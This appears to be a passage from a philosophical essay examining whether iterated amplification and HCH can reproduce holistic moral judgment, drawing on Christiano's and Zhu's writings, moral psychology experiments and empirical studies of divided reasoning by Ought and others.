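A defender may also argue that H's limitations disappear with enough time. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* sets out Christiano's view that any reasoner above a "universality threshold" can understand anything if it reflects for long enough. Christiano puts chimpanzees below the threshold and most people past a certain level of intelligence above it. The view assumes that every difficult insight comes from a chain of easier ones. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose formulas seemed to come to him complete, is an obvious challenge to that assumption.

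Zhu illustrates the idea with Fermat's last theorem, a famous problem about whole numbers that took mathematicians more than 350 years to solve. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years. Suppose also that at each step down, to 160, to 140 and to 120, a person needs 100 years to make the progress that the person above makes in one. Then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in

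2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years

The arithmetic is correct, but each step is an assumption, and Zhu offers the argument to people who already find those assumptions plausible. The argument also relies on the emulation argument to support its hand-offs. Two billion working years contain 1.6 × 10¹³ quarter-hours. If losses were never repaired, a chain that long with a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing something vital at each hand-off would survive about one time in nine million.

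Even granting all that, the ladder is a poor model for ethics. A slower mathematician can catch up because a proved lemma stays proved and checking each step doesn't take genius. Nothing similar guarantees that a hundred years of reflection by a selfish person will match one year by a kind person. The selfish person might spend the century refining arguments that the daughter owes her father nothing.

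Christiano has made a more modest guess. The reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* had asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had one day and ten queries. Such a tree has

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111

people in it, so it uses about a billion person-days, or three million years. Christiano thought this was roughly enough to get from knowing no calculus to discovering general relativity, provided that the nodes could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Here too, the example comes from a subject where someone can tell whether the result is any good. Nobody has proposed a comparable milestone in ethics that everyone would recognise on reaching it.

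### The authority of long reflection

Even if the tree matches a year of H's thinking, the holist still has to accept that H's verdict after a year deserves more trust than H's verdict today. This is generally reasonable, because time lets people find missing facts, notice that two of their opinions conflict, and get over their first reaction. Holists would find it hard to deny, because they already trust a good judge who takes in the whole case, and more time lets the judge take in more of it.

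But it isn't obvious that the benefits keep growing. Someone who thinks alone about a family's troubles for ten years may become strange, and a chain of copies is even more isolated, since everyone it consults is H. Zhu suggests that some people may have passed a threshold of rationality beyond which long thinking, free of adversarial pressure, leads them only to correct conclusions. That is easier to believe about mathematics than about ethics, where it assumes that there are correct conclusions and that two thoughtful people with different temperaments would end up agreeing. If they wouldn't, long reflection leads each of them to a more settled version of their own view, and the choice of H determines the verdict.

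When a critic asked online why anyone expected HCH to match a person thinking for a long time, Christiano replied that this was what he had in mind if all goes well, and added, "We don't know if all will go well." He also said that it isn't clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, and that HCH is one way of giving the phrase a definite meaning. People tend to assume that a person who thinks for a very long time keeps their good intentions. According to Christiano, this can't be taken for granted for HCH or for a real person who lived for 10,000 years.

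If HCH serves as the definition of long reflection, the emulation argument can't also be evidence that HCH gets long reflection right. A defender needs some independent reason to respect the result. Zhu's FAQ offers one, but it gives up part of the original claim. Zhu writes that you should expect an amplified assistant to reason in ways you approve of, but not to reason like you or reach the conclusions you would have reached. The result's authority then comes from a process in which every step looks sensible to you, rather than from your own considered judgment. A holist will object that a series of sensible steps can still miss the point of a case, because approving each of 8,000 pages of notes differs from looking at the case and seeing that the verdict fits.

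Over a year, moral judgment improves through experience as well as reflection. The adviser might learn more from a month of visiting care homes, or from a week of looking after the father, than from any amount of thinking about the letters. The thinkers in a tree can ask for new facts or send someone to find them, but they receive those facts as text.

Even a perfect tree would only reproduce the adviser's long reflection, but the question is the daughter's to answer. After a year of reflection, she might reach a different view for equally good reasons. The designers could use her as H instead, but then every copy would start out as exhausted as she is and feel as guilty about the promise.

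## Whether human moral thought is already made of small steps

All the replies so far accept that somebody has to judge the moral case as a whole, and they look for a place in the scheme for that person. A bolder reply is that people never judge a whole case in a single act. On this view, the adviser who thinks hard about the daughter's question moves from one small question to the next and reaches a verdict after many such steps. If so, amplification only distributes those steps among separate thinkers, and premise 4 of the objection is wrong to claim that the scheme divides up a judgment of the whole, because that judgment was already divided.

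### Two versions of the reply

The more sweeping version of this claim extends to ethics the assumption behind Christiano's universality threshold, that every difficult insight comes from a chain of easier ones. On this view, seeing what the daughter should do is one such insight. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* supports the assumption mainly with examples from mathematics.

Rafael Harth, who wrote *Intuition*, argues from introspection. Harth asked readers to multiply 12 by 17 in their heads and write down every thought that came to mind. Harth's own thoughts were 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, then 170 + 34. Faced with a problem too hard to solve in one go, Harth's mind produced an easier problem. Choosing a Christmas present works similarly. People who don't want to settle for a bottle of wine ask themselves what their friend's hobbies are, or what she has complained about lately. The argument has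 four premises:

1. People solve some problems in a single step, with a cognitive primitive.
2. When no primitive solves a problem, some primitive turns it into a smaller problem.
3. Thinking for a long time consists mostly of posing such problems and solving them, in alternation.
4. So the process of understanding a problem is itself a case of factored cognition.

The defender again needs one more premise, that moral thinking is ordinary thinking about a moral subject. This is plausible, since an adviser who wonders why the father wanted the promise is thinking in much the same way as someone who wonders what a friend would like for Christmas.

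Harth did not draw the conclusion that defenders want. Compare H, who has one hour at the top of a tree, with the same person thinking alone for a hundred years. Both pose one subproblem at a time, so dividing the problem can't be the difference between them. Harth thinks the difference is how often each can alternate between asking and answering. If understanding a problem helps people ask better questions about it, each answer adds a fraction c to what they already understand, and after t questions their progress is

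f(t) = (1 + c)^t

Suppose each answer adds 10% and H has time for 20 questions. H starts at 1 and reaches about 6.7. The solitary thinker spends only seconds on each question and gains a thousandth as much from it, so needs about 19,000 questions to catch up. But a hundred years is enough time for millions of questions, and after one million the formula gives a 44-digit number. H can never solve a problem of difficulty 7, however large the tree below H is, because H runs out of time even if every subanswer is perfect.

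Harth argues that asking the tree what to ask next doesn't help much, because the best next question usually depends on the answers so far. Harth came to suspect that finding the right subproblems is most of the work of thinking. Harth also gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show that people new to a subject, with 30 minutes each, could solve the hardest exercise in a textbook by working as a strong HCH.

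The model fits mathematics better than it fits the daughter's question, where a dozen good questions might be enough. It also assumes that H can't pass partial progress to a fresh copy, whereas the emulation argument proposes that H do so. But if Harth is right that finding subproblems takes most of the effort, the fact that people think in steps does little to help defenders, because H still has to find the steps.

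### Intuition and cognitive primitives

*Intuition* quotes a podcast in which the AI researcher Rohin Shah raises the objection that some people solve very hard problems almost instantly and can't say how, which doesn't sound like something that can be broken into small steps.

Harth replies that intuition is not a separate way of thinking. Someone who catches a ball has in effect worked out its path without noticing any calculation, and most people just know that 8 × 5 is 40. Nobody calls either of these intuition. In Harth's view, people use the word only for results they can't explain afterwards. A mathematician may feel sure that a conjecture is true, find a short proof two minutes later, and from then on cite the proof, even though it isn't why they first believed the conjecture.

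This account removes the contrast between intuition and reasoning by making all thinking resemble intuition. Even someone carefully multiplying 12 by 17 can't see how they got 170 from 10 times 17. A scheme that divides up thinking can therefore either help people acquire new primitives or work with the ones they have.

A tree can't acquire many new primitives, because they take long experience to develop. Harth mentions the popular figure of 10,000 hours to master a field, while doubting that it is literally true. That is 40,000 times as long as a node with 15 minutes has. One person who thought for a very long time could keep adding primitives. Distillation partly gets around this limit, because X trains on thousands of cases, but X learns from the team's verdicts and so from whatever primitives the team had.

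In ethics, the primitives probably include noticing that someone is ashamed, hearing that a joke is really a request, and sensing that a promise has become a burden to the person who asked for it. A nurse with thirty years on a dementia ward has many of these. If H is a clever 25-year-old philosopher, ten thousand copies of H have only the primitives that H has.

### Ramanujan and the house numbers

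Shah's example was the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, and Zhu devoted a separate post to him, *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* The post retells a famous story about a puzzle he solved. A street has houses numbered from 1 to n, with n between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. The task is to find n and x. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a nested chain of fractions, that gave every solution for streets of any length. When asked how he did it, he said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

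It is possible to write the missing steps down. The condition on the street amounts to

x² = n(n + 1)/2

and multiplying by 8 and rearranging turns this into

(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1

This is an example of Pell's equation, which mathematicians have long solved with continued fractions. The answer for the street is n = 288 and x = 204. Someone who had worked with continued fractions for years could plausibly see the connection within a minute. Bruce Berndt, who proved the thousands of results in Ramanujan's early notebooks, believes Ramanujan worked out every step. Even his famous remark that 1729 is the smallest number expressible as a sum of two cubes in two ways was in a notebook he wrote before he came to Cambridge.

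Ramanujan's case may support the assumption that hard insights are chains of easier ones. But he had taken many of the steps years earlier, and by the time he heard the puzzle they had become a single step for him. People without that history can easily follow the steps above, but most would not have found them.

Zhu makes the same distinction between checking results and finding them. Mathematicians have confirmed nearly all of Ramanujan's results, so explicit reasoning can check them. But Zhu knows of no mathematician since who has reasoned in Ramanujan's style, and doubts that breaking the work into written steps could reproduce his intuitions. That matters for ascription universality, which requires a tree to know at least as much as an AI theorem-prover that worked as Ramanujan did. A commenter guessed that the tree would have to find out how the theorem-prover works and then reason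 in the same way. The computation this takes might grow far faster than the computation needed to run the theorem-prover.

In ethics, checking a judgment is no easier than reaching it. When the nurse feels that the father would hate the home, her colleagues can ask for her reasons, but they need the same kind of moral sense to judge those reasons.

### A skill that disappears when the sentence is cut up

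Christiano accepts that a tree will lose some abilities, and in *universality and security amplification* he discusses Dai's example of translation. If no translator reads the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds of amplification, the system may know no French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai explains this by suggesting that the translator may be able to use the knowledge only on inputs like the ones they learned from. If moral knowledge is similar, this is a serious problem for the care-home split. People learn to judge promises by living through episodes in which particular people make, keep and break them. The question "How binding is a promise of this kind?" is very different from those episodes, so the helper may answer it using very little of what they know about promises.

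Dai also asked how a tree could match a good machine translator if its members saw only fragments. He could think of only one method, in which each person acts as a "human transistor" and carries out part of the machine's computation without using their own knowledge of either language. Christiano preferred to have the tree work out the sentence's meaning through explicit questions. Dai pointed out that the system would then have to learn linguistics on the way to learning translation, and that linguistics might be harder for a machine to learn. Christiano agreed that amplification is restricted in this way in general.

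The restriction is worse in ethics than in language. Linguists agree on a good deal of grammar, but people with moral theories disagree with one another, and many people judge well without any theory of what they are doing. A tree that could no longer recognize betrayal would need an explicit account of it instead.

### Using a heuristic without breaking it down

Christiano's suggestion that the tree consult outside experts only moves the problem to them, but Zhu reports a second reply. Asked about tasks like translation, Christiano said something to the effect that at some point people will probably have to rely on a "brute statistical regularity", the observation that X commonly leads to Y, without breaking it down further. In the discussion under Dai's post, Christiano argued that a system that notices a correlation but can't understand what lies behind it has no choice but to act on the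 correlation, and that a human assistant trying their best to help would have to do the same.

In ethics, a node could use the rule "when a case strikes me as a betrayal, it usually is one" without having to say what betrayal consists of. Allowing such rules is a sensible concession that holists should welcome, because it brings a judgment of the whole back into the tree as one of the steps. But a defender who allows them can no longer say that dividing a moral question adds nothing foreign to human moral thought, since some of the steps would be lost if they were divided.

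Christiano has also explained when a reasoner may trust an intuition it can't analyse. It can do so "because it works", meaning that the intuition has a good record on cases where someone could check. The difficulty is extending that trust to cases where nobody can. Consider two hypotheses about the nurse:

A: her moral sense is right in general.
B: her moral sense is right only in the cases that other people can check.

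Both predict a perfect record on the checkable cases, so that record can't favour either:

P(A | record) / P(B | record) = P(A) / P(B)

A thousand successes on easy cases can't show whether someone's moral judgment extends to hard ones, because they would succeed on the easy cases either way. Anyone who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely will still think so afterwards. Christiano's method therefore depends on it being more plausible from the start that the judgment extends to hard cases. That seems reasonable for a kind and experienced nurse, and people make the same assumption whenever they take a hard question to someone who has handled easy ones well. It is less reasonable for a trained model, which might have learned the verdicts on clear cases and little else.

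### Moral perception at the leaves of the tree

If moral verdicts come from primitives, the leaves at the bottom of the tree still have those primitives. Each leaf is a copy of H and can read a short account of a case and see at once that something in it is cruel or unfair. Amplification therefore preserves moral perception for any case small enough to take in at a glance.

A fragment of a large case may be just as short, but it seldom looks incomplete. The helper with the gas question feels the alarm that H would feel on reading the same sentence, and responds to the fragment as if it were the whole case.

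Whether the leaves share H's perception also depends on the version of the scheme. Dai remarked that when each node may read only a few words, the lowest-level agents must think in very alien ways, because they lack human expectations about other people, common-sense judgment and values. In that version, the defender can't appeal to the good moral sense of the people at the nodes, because they never get to use it.

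### Psychological evidence that moral judgment has parts

Some psychologists think moral judgments have an internal structure even when they feel immediate. In *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007), John Mikhail compares moral judgment to understanding a sentence. On his account, a person who hears about a runaway trolley unconsciously works out the order of events, what causes what, which effects are good or bad, and which the agent intends. The person then applies rules, such as a ban on intentional battery and an exception for harm that the agent foresees but doesn't intend.

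In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) asked several thousand people online to judge trolley cases and explain their answers. About 85% thought it permissible to turn a trolley away from five people and towards one, but only about 12% thought it permissible to push a man in front of it to save the five. These cases differ in many ways, so the study also included a closely matched pair in which the trolley is turned onto a side track that loops back towards the five. In one, a heavy man on the loop stops the trolley, so his death is the means of saving them. In the other, a heavy object stops it, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. About 56% accepted the first and 72% the second. Few people could give a principle that explained why they judged the cases differently.

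Fiery Cushman's *Crime and Punishment* (2008) found evidence of two processes in moral judgment. In one story, Jenny is welding metal with a partner. The versions vary whether she believes she will burn her partner's hand, whether she wants to, and whether she does. People's judgments of whether she acted wrongly depended mostly on what she believed and wanted. Their judgments of how much blame or punishment she deserved also depended on whether she burned her partner.

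Another of Cushman's results helps the defender. When someone tried to kill a rival and failed, people assigned less punishment if the rival happened to die of an unrelated cause than if the rival survived. So how much the attempt counted depended on another feature of the case, as Dancy would predict, even though two separate processes produced the judgment. The holism of reasons is a claim about how considerations bear on a verdict, so a mind made of simple parts can satisfy it if one part can interfere with another.

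But the result doesn't support using a tree whose helpers work separately. A helper who judged only the attempt would recommend the same punishment in both versions. The tree's verdict would then differ from people's, though it would perhaps be better, since it is hard to see why an unrelated death should excuse a would-be killer.

### Psychological evidence for judgment of the whole

Jonathan Haidt, in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), argues that people usually reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards, much as a lawyer argues for a client. His best-known evidence comes from interviews with thirty students about a story in which an adult brother and sister sleep together once. The pair use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students condemned them. When the interviewer pointed out that the story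 ruled out each of the harms they mentioned, many gave up their reasons but kept their verdict.

If Haidt is right, the written subanswers in a tree may resemble the students' reasons, which were plausible but had little connection to what moves anyone. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* that many people don't believe the siblings' act would do no harm. Once they allowed for this, almost everyone had a reason. Haidt's theory also allows that other people's arguments can prompt new intuitions, which is roughly what a defender hopes subanswers will do for H.

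Peter Railton gives intuition more credit in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014). On his view, feelings of approval and unease come from a capacity that learns from experience, tracks risks and values, and often responds sensibly to things the person can't name. The siblings in Haidt's story took a serious risk, even if no harm resulted, and people's unease may be a response to that risk.

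*Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997) illustrates this kind of learning. Players drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Before healthy players could say what was wrong with the bad decks, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat when about to draw from them. Three of the ten never worked it out but still chose well. Maia and McClelland (2004) repeated the game with more careful questions and found that players who chose well could nearly always report useful knowledge about the decks. For amplification, this suggests that good questions may get more of a person's primitives into writing than the person would volunteer. But moral experience covers a lifetime, without the card game's four options and running score.

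The research most directly relevant to the holism objection concerns coherence. Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell argue in *Deontological Coherence* (2016) that people reach a moral judgment by adjusting many beliefs together until they fit. The considerations and the verdict influence each other.

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999), Holyoak and Simon gave students a legal case in which a company sues an investor over a message on an electronic bulletin board. One disputed point is whether such a board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. The students rated their agreement with each argument in isolation before they saw the case, and again after reaching a verdict. Their ratings shifted to support that verdict. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), Horne, Powell and Hummel found a similar effect on principles.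 People who had considered killing one patient to give five others his organs became less inclined to agree that one should always save the most lives, and the change lasted for hours.

Amplification with separate helpers collects people's first ratings, the ones they give in isolation. If mature moral judgment involves revising those ratings in light of one another, then H would normally go on to revise the helpers' answers.

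The revision is not necessarily an improvement. The students in the legal study read the same file, reached opposite verdicts, and moved their ratings in opposite directions. If there was a right answer about bulletin boards, at least one group moved away from it. A defender of amplification can therefore argue that what the separate helpers miss is bias, and point out that a judge who has already half decided to move the father will tend to find the promise less binding. The holist will reply that some adjustment is understanding, since learning that the father accepted the danger ought to change what the adviser thinks about the gas.

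Beliefs can also become coherent without a single mind surveying them all at once. Psychologists' computer models of coherence are networks in which the strength of each belief changes a little in response to the strengths of the beliefs linked to it. The network settles on a coherent verdict even though no part of it represents the whole. A strong HCH could work the same way. Ten helpers could each take one consideration and repeatedly revise their judgment of it after reading the other nine helpers' current judgments. Twenty rounds would take only 200 calls.

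The hard part is working out which beliefs support or oppose which others. Researchers decide this beforehand in the computer models, but in the care-home case somebody has to notice that a remark about a kitchen bears on the meaning of a promise.

### Fodor on central thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that anyone could draw up such a list of links in advance. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception and language depend on specialised systems that use only a limited store of information. A visual illusion persists even when you know it is one, because the visual system has no access to what you know. Fodor argued that forming beliefs, by contrast, depends in two ways on everything a person believes. It is isotropic, meaning that any of the person's beliefs may turn out to be relevant, however remote its subject. It is also Quinean, after the philosopher W.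 V. Quine, meaning that how well the evidence supports a belief depends on features of the entire body of beliefs, such as its overall simplicity.

If moral judgment is a kind of central thought in Fodor's sense, the holism objection is a special case of a more general problem. Isotropy is the easier of the two features for a tree to handle because it requires a wide search, which trees do well. Ten thousand helpers could each take one fact about the father and ask whether it bears on the promise, which no single adviser has the patience to do. They would miss facts that matter only in combination, and 10,000 facts form about 50 million pairs, but an unaided adviser would miss most of those combinations too. The Quinean feature is harder to handle because nobody can learn how well a set of beliefs fits together by inspecting them one at a time.

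Fodor accepted that a machine working in small local steps could in principle take account of everything by consulting every belief each time. He thought this would take far too long, so it could not be how people do it. Amplification has more time and more workers than a brain. People also fall well short of Fodor's description. They forget relevant facts and change their minds when someone rewords the question. Matching H's actual judgment is therefore easier for a tree than considering everything.

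The defender can also point out that each node is a copy of H, so it brings all of H's beliefs and experience to its small question. The helper who considers the gas knows as much about fathers, fear and old age as the adviser does, and lacks only the facts of this case. Fodor's point is therefore a weaker objection to a tree of copies than to a team of narrow specialists, as long as the nodes can read enough prose to use that background.

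### Hidden steps and written questions

The evidence supports the claim that moral judgment involves many steps, but those steps happen inside one brain. Amplification needs steps that someone can write down as questions and that a helper unfamiliar with the case can answer. People don't notice the steps Mikhail describes. Cushman's processes run in the same head and affect each other. In the legal study, each judgment changed as the others did. These results count against the view that judgment is a single indivisible act, but they don't show that several people could share the work by writing to each other.

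Christiano's argument that large trees are safe from manipulation makes the requirement stricter, because it needs the helpers to be strangers. In *universality and security amplification*, he measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the chance that a certain random process would come up with Q. Part of the time, the process picks a question at random and then picks one of its subquestions. A subquestion that could come from many different questions is therefore likely to turn up, which makes it simple, and simple questions are the ones people can check for hidden attacks. If every question has 16 subquestions, each has to discard about 5 bits of information about the question it came from. Roughly speaking, the helper should be unable to tell which of 32 equally likely questions lies behind it.

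"How great is the danger when a man with dementia leaves the gas on?" could come from a daughter, an insurer or a designer of cookers. But a helper asked "How much should the danger count, given that he would rather die early in his own kitchen and that his daughter promised never to put him in a care home?" could almost work out the original question. The holist wants the helper to receive the second question, but Christiano's security argument works best with the first.

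There is some evidence about how language models, the likely helpers in a real system, represent such conflicts. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) identified directions in the internal activity of small open models that mark each of six moral values, such as care or loyalty, and directions that mark dilemmas between two of them. The two values accounted for a share of 0.118 of the dilemma's direction, against 0.044 for mismatched pairs. So the models encode a dilemma as only partly composed of its values, though noise may explain some of the remainder, since each dilemma direction rests on at most 20 scenarios. The result does not show how models or people resolve dilemmas.

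Mikhail's steps come closer than anything else in the psychology to a list of written questions, so they are a good test of how much a stranger could do. Applied to the daughter's case, they might look like this:

| Step | Question | What a helper needs to know to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | What has happened so far, and what would follow if she moved him? | The bare facts |
| Causes | What harm might come from moving him, and what from leaving him at home? | The bare facts and something about dementia |
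| Good and bad effects | Would living in a care home be bad for him? | What he was afraid of |
| Intentions | Would she be moving him for his sake, for the neighbours' or for her own? | Her reasons, which she may not fully know herself |
| Rules | Would moving him break the promise? | What he meant by it, and the answers to the other four questions |

Someone can work out 10 × 17 without knowing that it is a step in working out 12 × 17. In the table, only the questions about events and causes come close to being that independent, and neither is a moral question.

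## What experiments on divided reasoning have found

Researchers have tested divided reasoning since 2018, mostly on puzzles, factual questions and texts with known answers. A few have led language models through moral questions step by step, but in those tests the model had the whole case available at every step. The evidence about ethics is therefore mostly indirect, and what it implies depends on whether moral questions resemble the tasks that divided well or the ones that didn't.

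### Puzzles that come apart by design

In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues gave the program that stood in for H the rules for splitting each problem, so nobody had to discover them. Training called that program 6,000 times for the easiest puzzle to supervise and 24,000 times for the hardest, finding shortest paths.

One of the puzzles is almost the opposite of a moral question as holists see it. A function gives every string of six binary digits the value −1, 0 or 1. The task is to add up the values of all the strings that match a pattern such as `0**1**`, where a star can be either digit. The program puts 0 in place of the first star and asks for the total, does the same with 1, and adds the results:

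total(`0**1**`) = total(`00*1**`) + total(`01*1**`)

In Moore's terms, the value of the whole is a + b, and c is always zero.

The program also returned a question mark when the subanswers conflicted or were inconclusive, so some failures were visible. The three answers in the care-home case would not have produced a question mark, because "very binding", "very great" and "a great deal" don't contradict one another.

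### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) used people in place of the program. A member of Ought's staff read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The staff member then built a small tree of subclaims and supporting quotations, and a colleague added quotations against each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed.

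Ought analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 claims, 24 of which were true. The table shows the results with the scoring rules that worked best at each depth.

| What the judges had to go on | Claims accepted | True claims among those accepted | Share of true claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 | 2 | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 11 | 9 | 36% | 65% |
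| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 11 | 10 | 42% | 69% |

Judges who each saw one step could tell some good arguments from bad ones. The claims they accepted were usually true, but they rejected more than half of the true claims. Ought chose the scoring rules after seeing the data, and two other reasonable rules lowered the accuracy of the deepest trees to 59% and 55%. The judges disagreed so much about individual steps that the result depended heavily on which judges were counted.

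The mistakes matter more for ethics than the averages. In one review, Ebert called a group of activists "rich kids" and "brats", and a false claim said that they were in high school. The quotations support the claim until you learn from elsewhere in the review that one of them is a college graduate. Ought describes the pattern with probabilities, where S is the false claim, q the quotation and t the whole text:

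P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

Often no short quotation could correct the impression, because the relevant context was scattered over a review of up to 5,000 characters. This closely resembles Dancy's claim about reasons, except that here the whole changes what a piece of evidence supports. The father's letters could mislead a helper in the same way.

Under one of the scoring rules, half of the true claims that the judges wrongly rejected rested on evidence too indirect for a small tree. One film review, for example, describes a decent woman called Ruth who puts up with a racist at work, a driver belching smoke and a stranger who spoils a plot twist in her new book. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence is much evidence of its quality.

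Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases, though the experiment did not show that two-level trees did better than one-level trees. The staff who wrote the claims knew the purpose of the test and chose claims that would suit small trees, so the results may overstate how well the method works. The experiment is still the most relevant of the early ones, because its standard of correctness was the judgment of someone who had read the whole text.

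### Solving problems in ten-minute turns

The emulation argument, in which each thinker leaves notes for the next, has also been tested. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment, run between September and November 2018, in which 103 programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need some code. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed over to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper.

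The players started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of total work, an average of 72 minutes per problem attempted. A player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. The comparison is rough because the players spread their turns unevenly and abandoned many problems early. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

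The longest chain had 41 players and failed partly because of one wrong line of code. Nobody found it because ten minutes was too short to understand both the problem and the program. The players knew that something was wrong because Project Euler rejects wrong answers. A chain of 41 advisers who had misread the father's remark about his kitchen would have given the daughter a verdict without any such check.

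One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players started to label their notes so that others could skip parts, and some spent their turns tidying up. With practice, a team might have become much better at working this way.

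Tidier notes would help moral reflection too, but the relay went best when a step was self-contained, and few steps in the daughter's case are. Goldhaber and Evans also mention research on how people pass on strategies for using a tool. It found that explaining why a strategy works could make the next person do worse, and the researchers suspected that the explanation stopped people from experimenting. A note explaining why the promise isn't binding might likewise stop later copies of H from rereading the letters.

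### Language models that answer their own subquestions

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest measurement of what is lost when subquestions are answered in isolation. A language model from Anthropic answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions using different methods of reasoning. In one version, the model wrote and answered subquestions in a single text, with everything so far visible. In another, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context without the original question, as a node in a tree would.

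They also measured faithfulness, meaning how far the model's written reasoning reflects what determines its answer. In one test, they put a mistake into the reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed. If it seldom changes, the model isn't relying on what it wrote. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and they measured how much accuracy fell.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
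|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no written reasoning | 79.7% | Not applicable | 16.6 points |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one shared context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

The last two rows differ mainly in what the model could see when it answered a subquestion. Compared with giving no reasoning, subquestions raised accuracy by 5.9 points with a shared context and by 2.1 points with separate contexts. Separating the contexts therefore removed almost two thirds of the benefit, even on factual questions such as whether one band formed before another. The model also sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context, and then repeated them.

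In return, the isolated helpers were much harder to sway, because a user's suggestion can't influence a subquestion that doesn't mention it. If the daughter writes that she has already made up her mind, a helper who reads only about the gas doesn't know her opinion and can't adjust the answer to please her. Defenders of amplification can fairly count this in favour of isolation, since it suggests that separating helpers protects them from some bias, even though it also deprives them of some context. The person at the top still reads the suggestion, which may be why accuracy fell at all.

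These figures come from one model, now several generations old, and a newer model might lose less. But in the same year Ought published more encouraging results in *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023). The researchers improved a program made of many language-model calls by finding the step that failed, splitting it further or giving it more context, and trying again. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% at judging how well patients kept to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about research papers.

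The method relies on having the right answers, as Reppert and colleagues always did, because a developer uses them to tell when a step has failed. In ethics the developer would have only a person's judgment of the whole case to go by, and a holist would then ask why that person doesn't just answer the question.

Reppert and colleagues also report an earlier finding by Press and colleagues (2022) that bears directly on premise 4 of the holism objection. When a model had answered every subquestion correctly, it still got the overall question wrong about 40% of the time. So recombination can be a problem even for plain facts. This error rate fell when the model reasoned step by step, and fell further when it asked itself follow-up questions.

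### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

Large teams of AI agents now solve problems that no single person could. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026) reports that the work took about 10,000 agents and 88 hours, which is about a hundred years of agent time if all of them ran throughout.

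This shows that many short-lived workers can achieve something remarkable together. It is weaker evidence for Ought's hypothesis, since the number of agents doesn't indicate how much of the whole problem each one saw. Mathematics also has a safeguard that ethics lacks, because computers can check proofs.

Suppose a team wants to prove a theorem T and splits it into lemmas L1 to L5. Someone states each lemma in a formal language, with every condition it needs, so an agent can prove L3 without knowing what it is for. A program checks the proof of each lemma and the step from the five lemmas to T. This catches bad subanswers as well as bad recombination, where the lemmas are true but don't together prove the theorem.

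The check can work piece by piece because of a property of logical proof called monotonicity:

if A implies B, then A and C together imply B

If Dancy is right, moral reasons differ from proved lemmas, which stay true whatever an agent learns about the rest of the problem. "He made her promise" supports keeping the promise, but "he made her promise, and all he feared was neglect" may not. A helper's correct answer about the first description can stop being correct when the detail about neglect is added.

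A checker also makes a very unreliable team usable. If each attempt at a lemma has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success, and the checker will find it. With 10,000 attempts at a moral question, there might be ten excellent answers among 9,990 poor ones, but someone would have to recognise the good ones.

A computer can also check a proof that no one understands. Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems*, reports that mathematicians found the Navier–Stokes proof almost incomprehensible, yet it is still a proof. But the daughter would have no reason to accept a moral verdict that no one could understand.

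In mathematics, people still have to make one judgment of the whole, which is whether the formal statement of T says what they meant to ask. A theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, though, so one person can often read all of it. In the care-home case, the equivalent would be a short statement of the conditions a right answer must satisfy, and writing it would already require most of the moral reasoning.

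### Moral questions in steps

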